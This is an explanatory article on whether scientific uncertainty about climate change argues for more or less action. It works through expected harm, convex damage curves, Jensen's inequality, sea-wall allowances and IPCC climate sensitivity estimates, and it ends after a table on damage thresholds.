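# Whether scientific uncertainty about a catastrophe argues for more or less action

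## The two opposite conclusions drawn from uncertain science

Scientific uncertainty about a hazard is a lack of precise knowledge about how likely the hazard is, how much harm it would do, or what would reduce that harm. Governments can rarely wait for this uncertainty to be resolved. They have had to make decisions about toxic chemicals, new medicines, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence while researchers were still working out how dangerous each was. The most developed theory on the subject and most of the standard arguments come from work on climate change.

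People who agree about the state of the evidence still draw opposite conclusions from it. Some say the science is unsettled, so costly action should wait. Others say the outcome could be far worse than the best guess, so action is more urgent.

### The case for waiting and the case for urgency

Politicians usually add the case for waiting to a complaint about cost. In *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol*, US President George W. Bush (2001) told four senators that the government should not impose limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. He warned that such limits would raise electricity prices during energy shortages, then added that care was especially necessary "given the incomplete state of scientific knowledge" about the causes of climate change and the solutions to it. The letter does not explain why incomplete knowledge should count against limits rather than for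 them. In other remarks that year, Bush (2001) came close to the opposite view, saying that nobody could be certain what level of warming was dangerous but that work on the causes could begin while the uncertainties remained.

The economist David Friedman, in *Climate*, supplies the missing step. A common reply to people who want to wait is that a government can simply average the possible costs of warming, weighting each by its probability, and then take any precaution that costs less than the average. Friedman thinks this answers the wrong question. A government has to decide what to do now, and it will be able to decide again later, when it knows more. Waiting may make the problem more expensive to deal with, but it also gives the government a better idea of which precautions are worth paying for. Uncertainty that will shrink over time is therefore a reason against immediate action. Friedman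 also doubts that warming will do net harm, though the argument does not need that doubt. What it does need is a low price for delay. Friedman cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that fifty years of waiting would cost $4.1 trillion, and works this out at under 0.1% of world output a year. (Nordhaus thought the same figure a good reason to act.)

The case for urgency starts from the fact that an estimate can be wrong in either direction. Jacoby and Prinn (1994), in *Uncertainty In Climate Change Policy Analysis*, pointed out that an uncertain estimate has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so the effects of warming could be much worse than expected. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) made a bolder claim in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*. They argued that if the average estimate of warming stays the same but becomes less certain, the expected damage from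 unabated emissions rises, provided that damage accelerates as the planet warms. On their view, uncertainty about the climate is a reason for more concern about unabated warming.

Jacoby and Prinn were unhappy with both conclusions in their crude forms, and thought each let people avoid a hard decision. "We cannot rule out disaster, so cut emissions drastically now" leaves out the economic cost and political difficulty of sudden, massive cuts. "The effects are uncertain, so wait for clearer evidence" leaves out the upper limit and the fact that the main greenhouse gases stay in the air for decades or centuries.

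### Expected harm, spread and climate sensitivity

Lewandowsky's version of the case for urgency is an arithmetic argument that uses three terms. *Climate sensitivity* is the eventual global warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Lewandowsky and colleagues, relying on research from 2007 and 2008, put it at around 3°C, with a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C. The *spread* of a quantity is how widely its possible values scatter around their average, usually measured by the standard deviation. *Expected harm* is the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up.

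An invented example shows how these fit together. Suppose that climate sensitivity is either 2°C or 4°C, with equal probability, and that a doubling of carbon dioxide would do $10 trillion of harm in the milder case and $50 trillion in the worse one. The average sensitivity is 3°C. Each possible value lies one degree away from that average, so the standard deviation is 1°C. Expected harm is

0.5 × $10 trillion + 0.5 × $50 trillion = $30 trillion.

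Now suppose that scientists discover they were overconfident, and that the two equally likely values are 1°C and 5°C. The average is still 3°C, but the spread has doubled. If one degree of warming does no harm and five degrees do $100 trillion, expected harm rises to $50 trillion. The rise depends on these harm figures. If each degree did $10 trillion of harm, expected harm would be $30 trillion in both cases.

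Expected harm is a weighted average, and no possible loss in this example is exactly $30 trillion. It matters because most economists use it as part of a rule for decisions under uncertainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* describes the rule: a decision-maker should weight the value of each possible consequence by its probability, add these up for each available action, and choose the action with the highest total. Expected harm is the part of each total that comes from losses.

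The rule also requires every harm to be expressed in a common unit, including harms to people centuries from now, and economists reduce distant losses by a yearly discount rate. In an example from Lewandowsky and colleagues, a loss of $1,000,000 in 300 years counts as about $50,000 today at a rate of 1%, but less than 50 cents at 5%. So a figure like $50 trillion includes an ethical judgement about future people that better climate measurements will not settle.

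### Four things that people call uncertainty

The example above concerned uncertainty about *how large* an effect will be. Both sides accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet, and the open question is by how much. Lewandowsky and colleagues mostly have this kind of uncertainty in mind, and it can last. The economist Thomas Schelling noted in *Climate Change* that the range for warming had stayed at about a factor of three for a quarter of a century, partly because researchers studying clouds and oceans kept finding complications that nobody had appreciated.

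Doubt about *whether the effect exists at all*, by contrast, lowers expected harm. If the original example, with 2°C and 4°C equally likely, also includes an even chance that carbon dioxide causes no warming, expected harm drops from $30 trillion to $15 trillion. The spread grows from 1°C to about 1.7°C, but the average falls because the added possibility is harmless. Someone with serious grounds for doubting that a hazard is real therefore has a reason to spend less on it, though $15 trillion in expected harm would still justify substantial spending. Those grounds are weak for climate change. Schelling points out that physicists have known for a century how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, and that the same theory explains why Venus is too hot for liquid water and Mars too cold. Doubt about a newer hazard might be reasonable, and the estimate of expected harm should then include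 it.

People can also be unsure which probabilities are right, which economists call ambiguity. Suppose one expert gives the 4°C case a probability of 20% and another gives it 80%. Expected harm is $18 trillion by the first estimate and $42 trillion by the second. A government that trusts the experts equally and averages their estimates again expects $30 trillion of harm, so their disagreement has no effect. A government that plans for the more pessimistic estimate will act on $42 trillion. The effect of uncertainty here depends on the rule for making decisions, and theorists disagree about the rule. The philosopher John Broome, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would have governments settle on the best probabilities they can and keep calculating expected harm. Other theorists want more cautious rules for such cases.

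Smith and Stern (2011), in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, think that a lot of climate science is in this position. They distinguish imprecision, where scientists can offer probabilities reliable enough to base a decision on, from ambiguity, where they cannot. They add that scientists can be confident about the general result without knowing the details. For example, a coffee cup that falls from a great height onto a hard floor will certainly break, even though nobody can calculate how many pieces it will break into.

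The last kind of uncertainty is about *what action would cost or achieve*. Smith and Stern draw the cost of cutting emissions as a band between a high and a low estimate, just as they do for the cost of climate damage. Discovering a cheap, clean source of energy would lower the band, and a serious flaw in a technology that governments were counting on would raise it. These changes would affect what a government gets for its money but not the expected harm of doing nothing, and this uncertainty can count against action as easily as for it. Bush's phrase about the causes of climate change and the solutions to it combines this kind of doubt with doubt about the climate itself, though the two need separate answers.

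### Two policies and two states of the world

Lewandowsky and colleagues lay out the decision in a table with two policies and two possible states of the world.

| | Climate sensitivity below 1°C | Climate sensitivity of 2°C or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut emissions rigorously** | Warming turns out harmless, and society has paid for cuts it did not need | Warming turns out to be a serious threat, and the cuts reduce the damage |
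| **Continue to emit** | Warming turns out harmless, and society has saved the cost of the cuts | Warming turns out to be a serious threat, and the damage is at its greatest |

Their main point, about the bottom row, is that doing nothing about emissions is a choice with consequences, though people tend to treat it as the neutral default. A society that carries on as usual adds carbon dioxide to the air every day, and people should compare the consequences with those of the alternatives. Smith and Stern say much the same about inaction, and conclude that opponents of action have to show that the risks are small, not just that the outcomes are uncertain.

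This seems right, but it favours the top row less than it may appear to. If both rows are choices, then supporters of cuts must justify their choice too, because the top left cell is a real loss. Jacoby and Prinn observe that spending money on controlling emissions leaves less to invest elsewhere, which makes later generations permanently poorer than they would have been. The table contains no probabilities or amounts, so it is not enough on its own to decide between the rows. It also leaves out moderate cuts, and small cuts now that could be increased later. Lewandowsky and colleagues grant that the table is a simplification.

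They find two usual ways of choosing a row insufficient. Cost-benefit analysis depends too heavily on the discount rate. The precautionary principle (roughly, that a possible harm can justify protection before anyone has proved it) gives no guidance when the precaution is itself dangerous, as expanding nuclear power to replace coal might be. They look instead for more modest results, of the form "this expected damage is greater than that one", which hold for a wide range of assumptions.

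### What exactly has to wait

"Let's wait until we know more" can mean delaying a rule or delaying the hazardous activity, and these lead to opposite results. When a regulator is unsure about a new drug, the company has to wait for more evidence before selling it. But if a government waits for more evidence about carbon dioxide before regulating it, the emissions continue in the meantime.

Schelling rejects two opposite responses to uncertainty. One is to do nothing until we are sure that acting is safe, which Schelling sees in European attitudes to genetically modified food and in American rules for medicines. The other is to do nothing until we are sure that inaction is dangerous, which he sees in the Bush administration's statements on climate. Schelling thinks neither makes economic sense and that governments should weigh costs, benefits and probabilities as well as they can. Governments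 already do this with terrorism, inflation and infectious disease. They take some measured action in advance when the damage is likely enough and large enough, much as a household buys insurance.

### Three questions that the arguments run together

Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from answering different questions. One is whether uncertainty raises the expected harm of carrying on, another is whether it makes more action worthwhile, and a third is whether that action must happen now.

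Lewandowsky and colleagues' 2014 result answers only the question about expected harm. It concerns the bottom row of their table, and they left the case for cutting emissions to a companion article. The invented example shows why that case needs a separate argument. Doubling the spread of climate sensitivity raised expected harm from $30 trillion to $50 trillion. But if the only available measure costs $8 trillion and prevents $5 trillion of harm with either spread, it is still not worth buying.

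A recent American decision was based on this second question, whether action is worthwhile, though the case for it was at first partly scientific. In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and it based its limits on vehicle emissions on that finding. The EPA's *Reconsideration of 2009 Endangerment Finding and Greenhouse Gas Vehicle Standards* (2025) proposed withdrawing the finding, mainly on legal grounds, and offered "significant doubt" about its scientific reliability as an alternative ground. Climate scientists, including the National Academy of Sciences, strongly disputed the scientific part, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission*. A federal court also held that the government had broken the law when it set up the group of five scientists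 whose report the EPA had used.

The EPA went ahead without relying on that ground. In its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), it argued that it lacked legal authority, and that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would change global temperature and sea level too little to matter. Evidence that warming is real and dangerous does not rebut the second claim, which is about the effect of cutting those emissions. In 2009, by contrast, the agency had argued that although new vehicles produced only 4.3% of world emissions, every contributor had to do its part, because otherwise each could use its small share as an excuse.

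Friedman's argument is about timing. Someone could accept that uncertainty raises expected harm and that large cuts will eventually pay for themselves, and still agree with Friedman that the cuts should start later. According to Jacoby and Prinn, waiting is prudent if the uncertainty will shrink soon, while the stock of greenhouse gases grows only a little, but if the uncertainty will last a long time compared with the build-up of gases, each further year of waiting adds to the risk.

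The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with a choice between a low, cheap sea wall and a high, expensive one, when nobody knows how far the sea will rise. If builders can raise the low wall later at no extra cost, it is clearly the better start. More often, circumstances change during the delay and rule out some options, so the choice depends on whether that loss outweighs the value of what people would learn by waiting.

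## Why a wider range of outcomes can raise expected harm

In the invented example, doubling the spread of climate sensitivity while keeping its average the same raised expected harm only when each additional degree of warming did more damage than the last. In that case, the extra damage at high sensitivities outweighed the damage avoided at low ones.

### Convex damage and mean-preserving spreads

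Damage is *convex* if each further unit of the hazard does more harm than the last. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky explained the idea in a 2012 blog post for Shaping Tomorrow's World, *The Inescapable Implication of Uncertainty*, by asking whether an increase in climate sensitivity from 2.5°C to 3°C does as much damage as an increase from 4.5°C to 5°C. If the second increase does more, damage is convex over that range.

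A convex damage curve bends upwards, so a straight line joining any two points on it lies above the curve between them. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected damage is the average of the two damages, which is the height of the line's midpoint. The point on the curve directly below shows the damage from the average warming, which is therefore less than the expected damage.

A *mean-preserving spread* scatters the possible values more widely without changing their average. For example, an even chance of 2°C or 4°C might become an even chance of 1°C or 5°C. Lewandowsky and colleagues explain why the average has to stay fixed. Estimates of climate sensitivity are lopsided, with a long tail of high values. Stretching that tail while keeping the most likely value fixed also raises the average, so nobody can tell how much of the extra damage comes from greater uncertainty and how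 much from the higher average. If the average stays fixed instead, the most likely value falls as the spread grows, which makes the comparison cautious.

### Jensen's inequality

The Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published the general theorem in 1906. If damage is a convex function of warming, the average of the possible damages is at least as great as the damage from the average warming.

The proof is short. Write D(T) for the damage from T degrees of warming and m for the average warming. Draw the straight line that just touches the damage curve at m, and call its slope k. A convex curve never drops below such a line, so for every possible T

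D(T) ≥ D(m) + k × (T − m).

Now average both sides over all the possible values of T, weighting each by its probability. Values above m cancel values below it, so the average of T − m is zero and the last term disappears:

average of D(T) ≥ D(m).

If the damage curve bends upwards everywhere and there is any uncertainty about warming, expected harm is larger than the figure a planner gets by taking the best estimate of warming and looking up the damage. If the curve is a straight line, the two are equal.

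This compares uncertainty with certainty, whereas Lewandowsky's claim compares more uncertainty with less. The same theorem covers that case with one more step. Replacing each outcome with a gamble that has the same average can turn an even chance of 2°C or 4°C into an even chance of 1°C or 5°C. The 2°C outcome becomes a three-in-four chance of 1°C and a one-in-four chance of 5°C, and the 4°C outcome becomes the reverse. By Jensen's inequality, neither replacement can lower expected harm, so expected harm is at least as high for the wider range as for the narrower one.

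When damage equals T squared, it is possible to say exactly how much the uncertainty adds. Write each possible value as the average plus a deviation, T = m + e. Then

T² = m² + 2me + e².

The deviations average zero, so the middle term drops out. The average of e² is the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. Therefore

expected damage = m² + variance.

The first term is the damage from the average warming, and the second is the damage added by uncertainty. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the second term.

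### Annan's example

In *The costs of uncertainty*, the climate scientist James Annan (2012) illustrated this with numbers. He assumed that carbon dioxide doubles and then stays constant, and that T degrees of warming cost 0.284 × T² per cent of GDP. He based that formula on DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. In each uncertain case below, the two outcomes are equally likely.

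| Possible warming | Standard deviation | Average of T² | Expected loss (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C for certain | 0°C | 9 | 2.6 |
| 2°C or 4°C | 1°C | 9 + 1 = 10 | 2.8 |
| 1°C or 5°C | 2°C | 9 + 4 = 13 | 3.7 |
| 0°C or 6°C | 3°C | 9 + 9 = 18 | 5.1 |

The first degree of spread adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the expected loss here, but the third adds 1.4. In the bottom row, the expected loss is double the loss from a certain 3°C, even though there is a 50% chance of no warming.

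A reader who taught mathematics objected in the comments that it must matter where the low point of the damage curve is. He suggested a loss of 0.284 × T × (T − 10), which is also convex but makes 5°C of warming the best possible outcome, with a gain of 7.1% of GDP. Annan agreed that warming would then be a benefit, but said that uncertainty around 5°C would still reduce the benefit. For example, an even chance of 4°C or 6°C gives an expected gain of 6.8%. So the theorem can be used to work out which way the expected result moves when the spread grows, but not whether warming is harmful.

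### Lewandowsky's simulations

Real estimates of climate sensitivity cover a continuous range, so Lewandowsky and colleagues simulated one with a lognormal distribution, which has no values below zero and a long tail of high ones. They kept the average at 3°C, raised the standard deviation in steps from 0.5°C to 2.5°C, and drew 10,000 values at each step.

The chance of a sensitivity above 5°C rose from 0.06% to 14.5%, and the chance of one above 7°C rose from a negligible level to 6.8%. But mild outcomes also became more common. At the widest spread, 42.5% of the values were below 2°C, which policymakers have often treated as a safe limit for warming. Someone might reasonably ask why a society should not gamble on a mild outcome.

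The answer has to come from the damage curve. With damage set equal to T², in arbitrary units, average damage rose from 9.27 to 14.83, an increase of 60%. The formula above gives the same result, since the values drawn at the widest spread had an average of 2.98 and a standard deviation of 2.44, and 2.98² + 2.44² is 14.83. The simulation illustrates the theorem but gives no independent evidence for it, because once the researchers had chosen a convex curve and a fixed average, expected damage was bound to rise as the spread widened.

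Under the lognormal formula with the widest spread, the outcome would be milder than average most of the time. About 65% of the expected damage comes from the one case in seven in which sensitivity is above 5°C.

That setting is extreme, however. If their own likely range of 2 to 4.5°C covers about two thirds of the probability, the standard deviation is roughly 1.25°C. Uncertainty then makes expected damage about 17% higher than it would be at a certain 3°C, a much smaller but still notable increase.

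The result does not depend on the long upper tail. All of Annan's examples are symmetrical, and Lewandowsky and colleagues got the same increase with a symmetrical distribution. They also argue that the result holds under discounting and when experts disagree, though those claims need further assumptions.

### How high to build a sea wall

Convexity can come from physics as well as from economics. John Hunter, an oceanographer and one of Lewandowsky's co-authors, had already found a coastal example in *A simple technique for estimating an allowance for uncertain sea-level rise* (2012). To keep floods from becoming more frequent than they are now, a sea wall must be raised by more than the expected rise in sea level.

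The reason is that floods become rare very quickly as a wall gets higher. In Hunter's model, the expected number of floods over a given period is

N = e^((μ − z)/λ),

where z is the height of the wall and μ is the height that the sea would pass once in that period on average. The quantity λ describes the local tides and storm surges: raising the wall by λ cuts the number of floods by a factor of about 2.7. Hunter estimated it from tide records at 198 places around the world. It is about 0.06 m in Sydney and 0.12 m in Fremantle, on the other side of Australia.

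Suppose λ is 0.1 m and the sea will rise by either 0.4 m or 0.6 m, with equal probability. Floods become about 55 times as frequent in the first case and about 403 times as frequent in the second, for an average of 229. If the rise were certain to be 0.5 m, floods would become 148 times as frequent. The wall has to go up by 0.54 m to cancel out a factor of 229.

If the possible rises follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with standard deviation σ, the same reasoning gives

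required increase in height = expected rise + σ²/(2λ).

Lewandowsky and colleagues apply Hunter's method to an expected rise of 0.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.36 m. They conclude that defences must go up by about 1 m, twice the expected rise. This implies a λ of about 0.13 m, since 0.36² divided by 2λ, or 0.26, is 0.5.

This example exaggerates the effect because it combines the average from one projection with the spread from another. In Hunter's paper, the spread of 0.36 m belongs to a projection centred on a rise of 1 m. The projection Hunter took from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had an average of 0.54 m and a spread of only 0.17 m. The walls in his sample would have to be raised by an average of 1.44 m under the first projection, which is 44% more than the expected rise, and by 0.69 m under the second, which is 26% more. Uncertainty therefore still calls for higher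 walls, but not for walls nearly twice as high.

Hunter's method needs no economic damage function because it holds the expected number of floods constant, whatever each flood costs. It still relies on a convex curve relating sea level to flood frequency. Hunter points out that if this were a straight line, the required increase in wall height would equal the expected sea-level rise, however uncertain that rise was. The sea-wall argument nonetheless has better evidence behind it than the one about warming and GDP, because tide gauges provide decades of data on how often the sea reaches a given height, whereas nobody has observed a modern economy at 5°C of warming. Hunter does have to assume that storms and tides will vary around the new sea level as they did around the old one.

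Planners have adopted the method. The Met Office, the United Kingdom's weather and climate service, publishes such allowances for the country. *Allowances for evolving coastal flood risk under uncertain local sea-level rise* (2016) extends the idea to complete probability distributions for particular stretches of coast and lets planners choose their own time horizon and risk tolerance.

### Pile's objection and Annan's reply

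Ben Pile, a blogger and critic of environmentalism, thought Lewandowsky's 2012 posts were the precautionary principle in disguise. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2012) reprinted long extracts from his critique. Pile called the principle "risk analysis without numbers" and said it treats anything people can imagine as certain. He also thought the mathematics was confused, because "Uncertainty has no relation to actual risk." For example, a die is no more likely to land on a six because the thrower feels unsure.

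Annan replied that the argument is ordinary economic analysis under uncertainty and has nothing to do with the precautionary principle. He said he had not spelled it out in his own work because it was so elementary.

Annan is right about this. The precautionary principle starts from the mere possibility of harm, whereas an expected-harm calculation weighs every outcome by its probability, including the harmless ones. In the bottom row of Annan's table, 6°C of warming would cost 10.2% of GDP, but an even chance of no warming halves the expected loss. If damage rose quickly at first and then levelled off, more uncertainty would lower expected harm and weaken the case for action, a result no precautionary rule would produce.

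Other economists reason the same way. In *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty*, Wagner and Zeckhauser conclude that uncertainty about climate sensitivity significantly raises the expected cost of climate change, because each further degree of warming does much more damage than the last. In a working paper for the US Congressional Budget Office, Shirley and Swanson (2025) combined a distribution of temperatures for 2100 with a distribution of effects on GDP, rather than using a single average for each.

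One of Pile's supporters put his remark about the die more sharply in the comments on Annan's post, saying that there is only one true climate sensitivity and that Lewandowsky had drawn a distribution of people's estimates of it. Annan accepted this and said that the argument about expected harm relies on a Bayesian interpretation of probability, in which a probability expresses how confident someone should be given the available evidence. If a die has landed but is still under a cup, the number on top is settled, but anyone betting on it should still give a six a probability of one in six. Expected harm can likewise change with the evidence while the climate itself stays the same.

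Lewandowsky's wording made the confusion easy. He told readers that with greater uncertainty "you'll pay more for the damages arising from climate change", but the theorem does not imply this. The amount people eventually pay depends on the true climate sensitivity, and could be less than the best estimate suggested.

Pile also argued that environmentalists have overestimated risks before, citing acid rain, ozone depletion and the Y2K computer bug among other examples. These are poor examples, since people took expensive action against all three. As another commenter on Annan's post noticed, Pile is claiming that the *average* estimate is too high. If he were right, expected harm would be lower than people think, but a wider spread around the corrected average would still raise it.

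### How convex is climate damage?

Annan told the mathematics teacher that convexity was the one thing all economists agreed on about climate damage. That was a fair description of the models in 2012. Most recent estimates are still convex, but some are less convex than T², and one influential average is nearly linear.

DICE still uses a quadratic curve. In its 2023 version, 3°C of warming costs 3.12% of output, compared with 2.6% in Annan's example. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) breaks this figure down. Published estimates of damage account for 1.62 percentage points, an adjustment for tipping points adds 1, and a judgement-based allowance for effects the studies left out adds the remaining 0.5. So almost half of the total comes from adjustments to the published estimates.

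*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares several damage functions in current use, including a number of quadratic ones such as the DICE curve. Another quadratic one comes from a widely cited 2015 study of national economies, in which productivity peaks at an average temperature of about 13°C and falls on either side. The study describes its curve as concave, which is consistent with Lewandowsky because the curve shows productivity, not damage. As temperatures rise past the peak, productivity falls faster and faster, so losses grow faster and faster.

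A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of earlier studies, gives a less steep curve. Howard and Sterner (2025), in *Methodology Matters*, put the damage from 3°C of warming at between 3.2% and 18.5% of GDP, depending on whether they include catastrophic effects and lasting effects on economic growth. In slides from January 2026, they report trying different powers of T and finding that T to the power of 1.5 fitted the data best. That curve is convex, but less so than T². The part for lasting effects on growth was a straight line.

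Howard and Sterner's data included a prominent paper on economic damage that researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) retracted in December 2025 after two published critiques, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). When Howard and Sterner replaced that paper with other work, the straight-line growth effect shrank by between a third and a half. The curved part hardly changed, so their evidence for convexity did not depend on the retracted paper.

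In *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (2024), the economist Richard Tol reached a different result. Tol fitted several curves to 69 published estimates and averaged the curves, giving more weight to those that fitted better. The resulting curve is "roughly linear". The candidates fitted the data about equally well, with a simple quadratic receiving a weight of 17% and a straight line 14%.

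The choice of curve matters to the argument. The table below compares a certain 3°C with an even chance of 1°C or 5°C, using Howard and Sterner's curve without the catastrophic and growth effects.

| Damage curve | Loss at a certain 3°C (% of GDP) | Expected loss with 1°C or 5°C | Increase due to uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tol's straight line | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| Howard and Sterner, T to the power of 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 17% |
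| DICE-2023, T² | 3.1 | 4.5 | 44% |

The height of the damage curve matters as well as how sharply it bends. If we include Howard and Sterner's catastrophic effects, the loss at 3°C is 12.5% of GDP, and the same uncertainty adds about 2.1 percentage points to the expected loss. That is more than the 1.4 points it adds in DICE, even though the DICE curve bends more sharply. However, the estimate of the catastrophic effects is very imprecise, and the data are consistent with no such effects.

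*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a guide to computing models of this kind, calls the damage function the most contested object in the field and says its convexity is among the main influences on the best level for a carbon tax. Aerts, Stracca and Trzcinska point out that tipping points such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet would make the function steeper at high temperatures. Its shape matters most at those temperatures, where economists have the least evidence. Only ten of the estimates that Tol collected are for warming above 5°C. Two of them, for about 7°C, put the loss at 5% and 25%.

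## When more uncertainty does not raise expected harm

The proof that more uncertainty raises expected harm assumes that the average outcome stays the same and that the damage curve bends upwards over the whole range of possible outcomes. These conditions do not always hold. In 2014, Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that "any appeal to uncertainty" gives people a stronger reason to worry about unabated warming. *Uncertainty as knowledge* (Lewandowsky, Ballard and Pancost, 2015) more accurately states that as uncertainty increases, "so often does the risk".

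### When the average moves

Doubt about whether an effect exists lowers expected harm. Suppose that damage, in arbitrary units, equals the square of warming in °C. If scientists who were certain of 3°C of warming now see a 70% chance of 3°C and a 30% chance of no warming, expected harm falls from 9 to 0.7 × 9 = 6.3.

The formula from the previous section (the average squared plus the variance) shows why. The average has dropped to 2.1°C, which cuts the first term from 9 to 4.41, and the new variance adds back only 1.89.

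For the average to stay at 3°C, the 70% case would have to be about 4.29°C, which would raise expected harm to about 12.9. Knowing less than we thought could therefore mean an expected harm of either 6.3 or 12.9, depending on whether the doubt only adds a harmless possibility or also makes the bad outcome worse. People who cite uncertainty as a reason to wait usually have the harmless possibility in mind, while Lewandowsky's theorem assumes that a worse outcome balances it.

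With this damage curve, if the average falls, expected harm rises only if the variance increases by more than the square of the average decreases. Small changes in the average therefore have a large effect. If the average is 3°C and the standard deviation is 1.25°C, lowering the average by just 0.2°C reduces expected harm unless the standard deviation rises to at least 1.65°C.

Wagner and Zeckhauser argue that the best estimate of warming and the uncertainty around it often change together. If temperatures turn out much lower than expected, scientists should lower their best estimate, but they should also suspect that they have missed something and widen the range. This is reasonable for a surprising result, but a lower estimate can also come from better measurements that narrow the range, and then both changes reduce expected harm.

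Carbon Brief's *Reconciling the science, economics and policy of climate sensitivity* (2013) describes how some commentators argued that governments could slow down after a prominent study suggested that the planet might respond less to greenhouse gases in the coming decades than scientists had thought. The researchers behind the study disagreed, saying that current policies would still be too weak even if the estimates came down a bit. Their argument depends on how much harm remains at the lower estimate, and would hold even if uncertainty had not grown.

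### The IPCC's wider range in 2013

The best-known attempt to weigh a lower estimate against a wider range concerns a change in the climate sensitivity estimates of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2007 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, with a best estimate of about 3°C. In 2013 it lowered the bottom of the range to 1.5°C, kept the top at 4.5°C and stopped giving a best estimate.

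In *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty*, Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2015) argued that this seemingly good news could be bad. They built a simple distribution to match each report.

| Climate sensitivity | Probability, 2007 report | Probability, 2013 report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90°C | 0% | 4% |
| 1.40°C | 7% | 13% |
| 1.75°C | 10% | 10% |
| 3.00°C | 66% | 0% |
| 3.32°C | 0% | 56% |
| 4.75°C | 13% | 13% |
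| 6.25°C | 4% | 4% |
| **Average** | **3.12°C** | **3.12°C** |

Ten percentage points of probability have moved from the middle to the low end, and the middle value has risen by about a third of a degree to keep the average the same. The chances of very high warming have not changed. This is a mean-preserving spread, and it raises expected harm by about 3.6% if damage is the square of warming.

Freeman and colleagues measure harm by the share of today's consumption that a society would give up to avoid warming. Besides convex damage, they allow for risk aversion, meaning that losing a dollar hurts more when people are poorer. Assuming that warming is unrelated to economic growth, they prove that any mean-preserving spread increases what society would pay if damage is convex, people are risk-averse, or both, as long as damage does not bend downwards and people do not enjoy risk. For a standard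 form of risk aversion, they also give an exact condition:

D″(T) > −γ × D′(T)² / (1 − D(T)).

Here D(T) is the share of consumption lost at T degrees, D′ is the slope of the damage curve, D″ is the rate at which the slope changes (positive if the curve is convex), and γ measures risk aversion. If γ is above zero, the right-hand side is negative, so the result can hold even if the damage curve is slightly concave.

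But risk aversion may add very little. On Tol's straight-line damage curve, an even chance of 1°C or 5°C of warming has the same expected cost as a certain 3°C, 2.4% of GDP. If γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 1, society would consider that gamble as bad as a certain loss of 2.41%. The harm increases, as the theorem predicts, but a hundredth of a percentage point is too little to affect policy.

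Freeman and colleagues then lower the average to 3.08°C by changing the middle value in the 2013 column from 3.32°C to 3.25°C. With a common damage formula and γ equal to 1, the harm that matters to society is proportional to T squared, so expected harm is again proportional to the variance plus the square of the average. Expected harm is still about 1% higher than in the 2007 column. It stays higher as long as the middle value is above 3.2155°C, where the average is about 3.06°C.

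But if the middle value had stayed at 3.00°C, as most readers of the 2013 report would probably have assumed, the average would be 2.94°C and expected harm would be about 7% lower than in 2007. The bad news therefore depends on an increase in the middle value that the IPCC never announced. One chapter of the 2013 report provides some support for that increase, since it mentions an average of 3.2°C. Wagner and Zeckhauser also point out that lowering the bottom of a lopsided range may raise the average if the greater uncertainty also stretches the upper tail. The paper shows that lowering the bottom of the range can be bad news, but it is much weaker evidence that the 2013 change was bad news.

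The IPCC's 2021 assessment narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C and restored a best estimate of 3°C. *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) also gives an estimate centred on 3.00°C. If the average stays there while the range narrows, expected harm falls. Lewandowsky and colleagues present this as the optimistic side of their argument.

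### Two exceptions with an unchanged average

More uncertainty about warming can lower the value of avoiding it, even when average warming stays the same and damage is mostly convex. This can happen through economic growth. If fast growth burns more fossil fuel, the hottest futures may also be the richest, so the worst damage would fall on people who can best afford it. In a later version of their paper, Freeman and colleagues tested this with 25,000 simulations of the next 50 years. When people were strongly risk-averse and the correlation between growth and warming was above about 0.4, uncertainty about temperature reduced what society would pay today to avoid warming. They doubt that anyone can predict the correlation, because cheap clean energy could make it negative.

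The other exception comes from using the standard deviation as the measure of uncertainty. Suppose that damage begins only at 5°C and then rises in a straight line, which makes the whole curve convex. Compare these two forecasts, both with an average of 3°C:

- an even chance of 2°C or 4°C, with a standard deviation of 1°C
- a 90% chance of 3°C, a 5% chance of 0°C and a 5% chance of 6°C, with a standard deviation of 0.95°C

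The forecast with the larger standard deviation has no expected harm, because warming never reaches 5°C. The other has a 5% chance of damage. The theorem still holds, because neither forecast is a mean-preserving spread of the other, but someone who compares only averages and standard deviations could rank the two in the wrong order. Freeman and colleagues construct a similar counterexample and doubt that real climate news would look like it.

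### Damage that jumps at a threshold

Some damage may happen all at once, as it would if an ice sheet survived up to a certain temperature and collapsed beyond it. If the entire loss happens at that threshold, expected harm is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that warming passes it. A damage curve with a step is not convex, so Jensen's inequality does not apply.

The simulation by Lewandowsky and colleagues shows what can happen instead. The average sensitivity is 3°C in both columns.

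| Threshold | Chance of passing it, standard deviation 0.5°C | Chance of passing it, standard deviation 2.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 99.1% | 57.5% |
| 3°C | 46.4% | 36.5% |
| 5°C | 0.06% | 14.5% |
| 7°C | about 0% | 6.8% |

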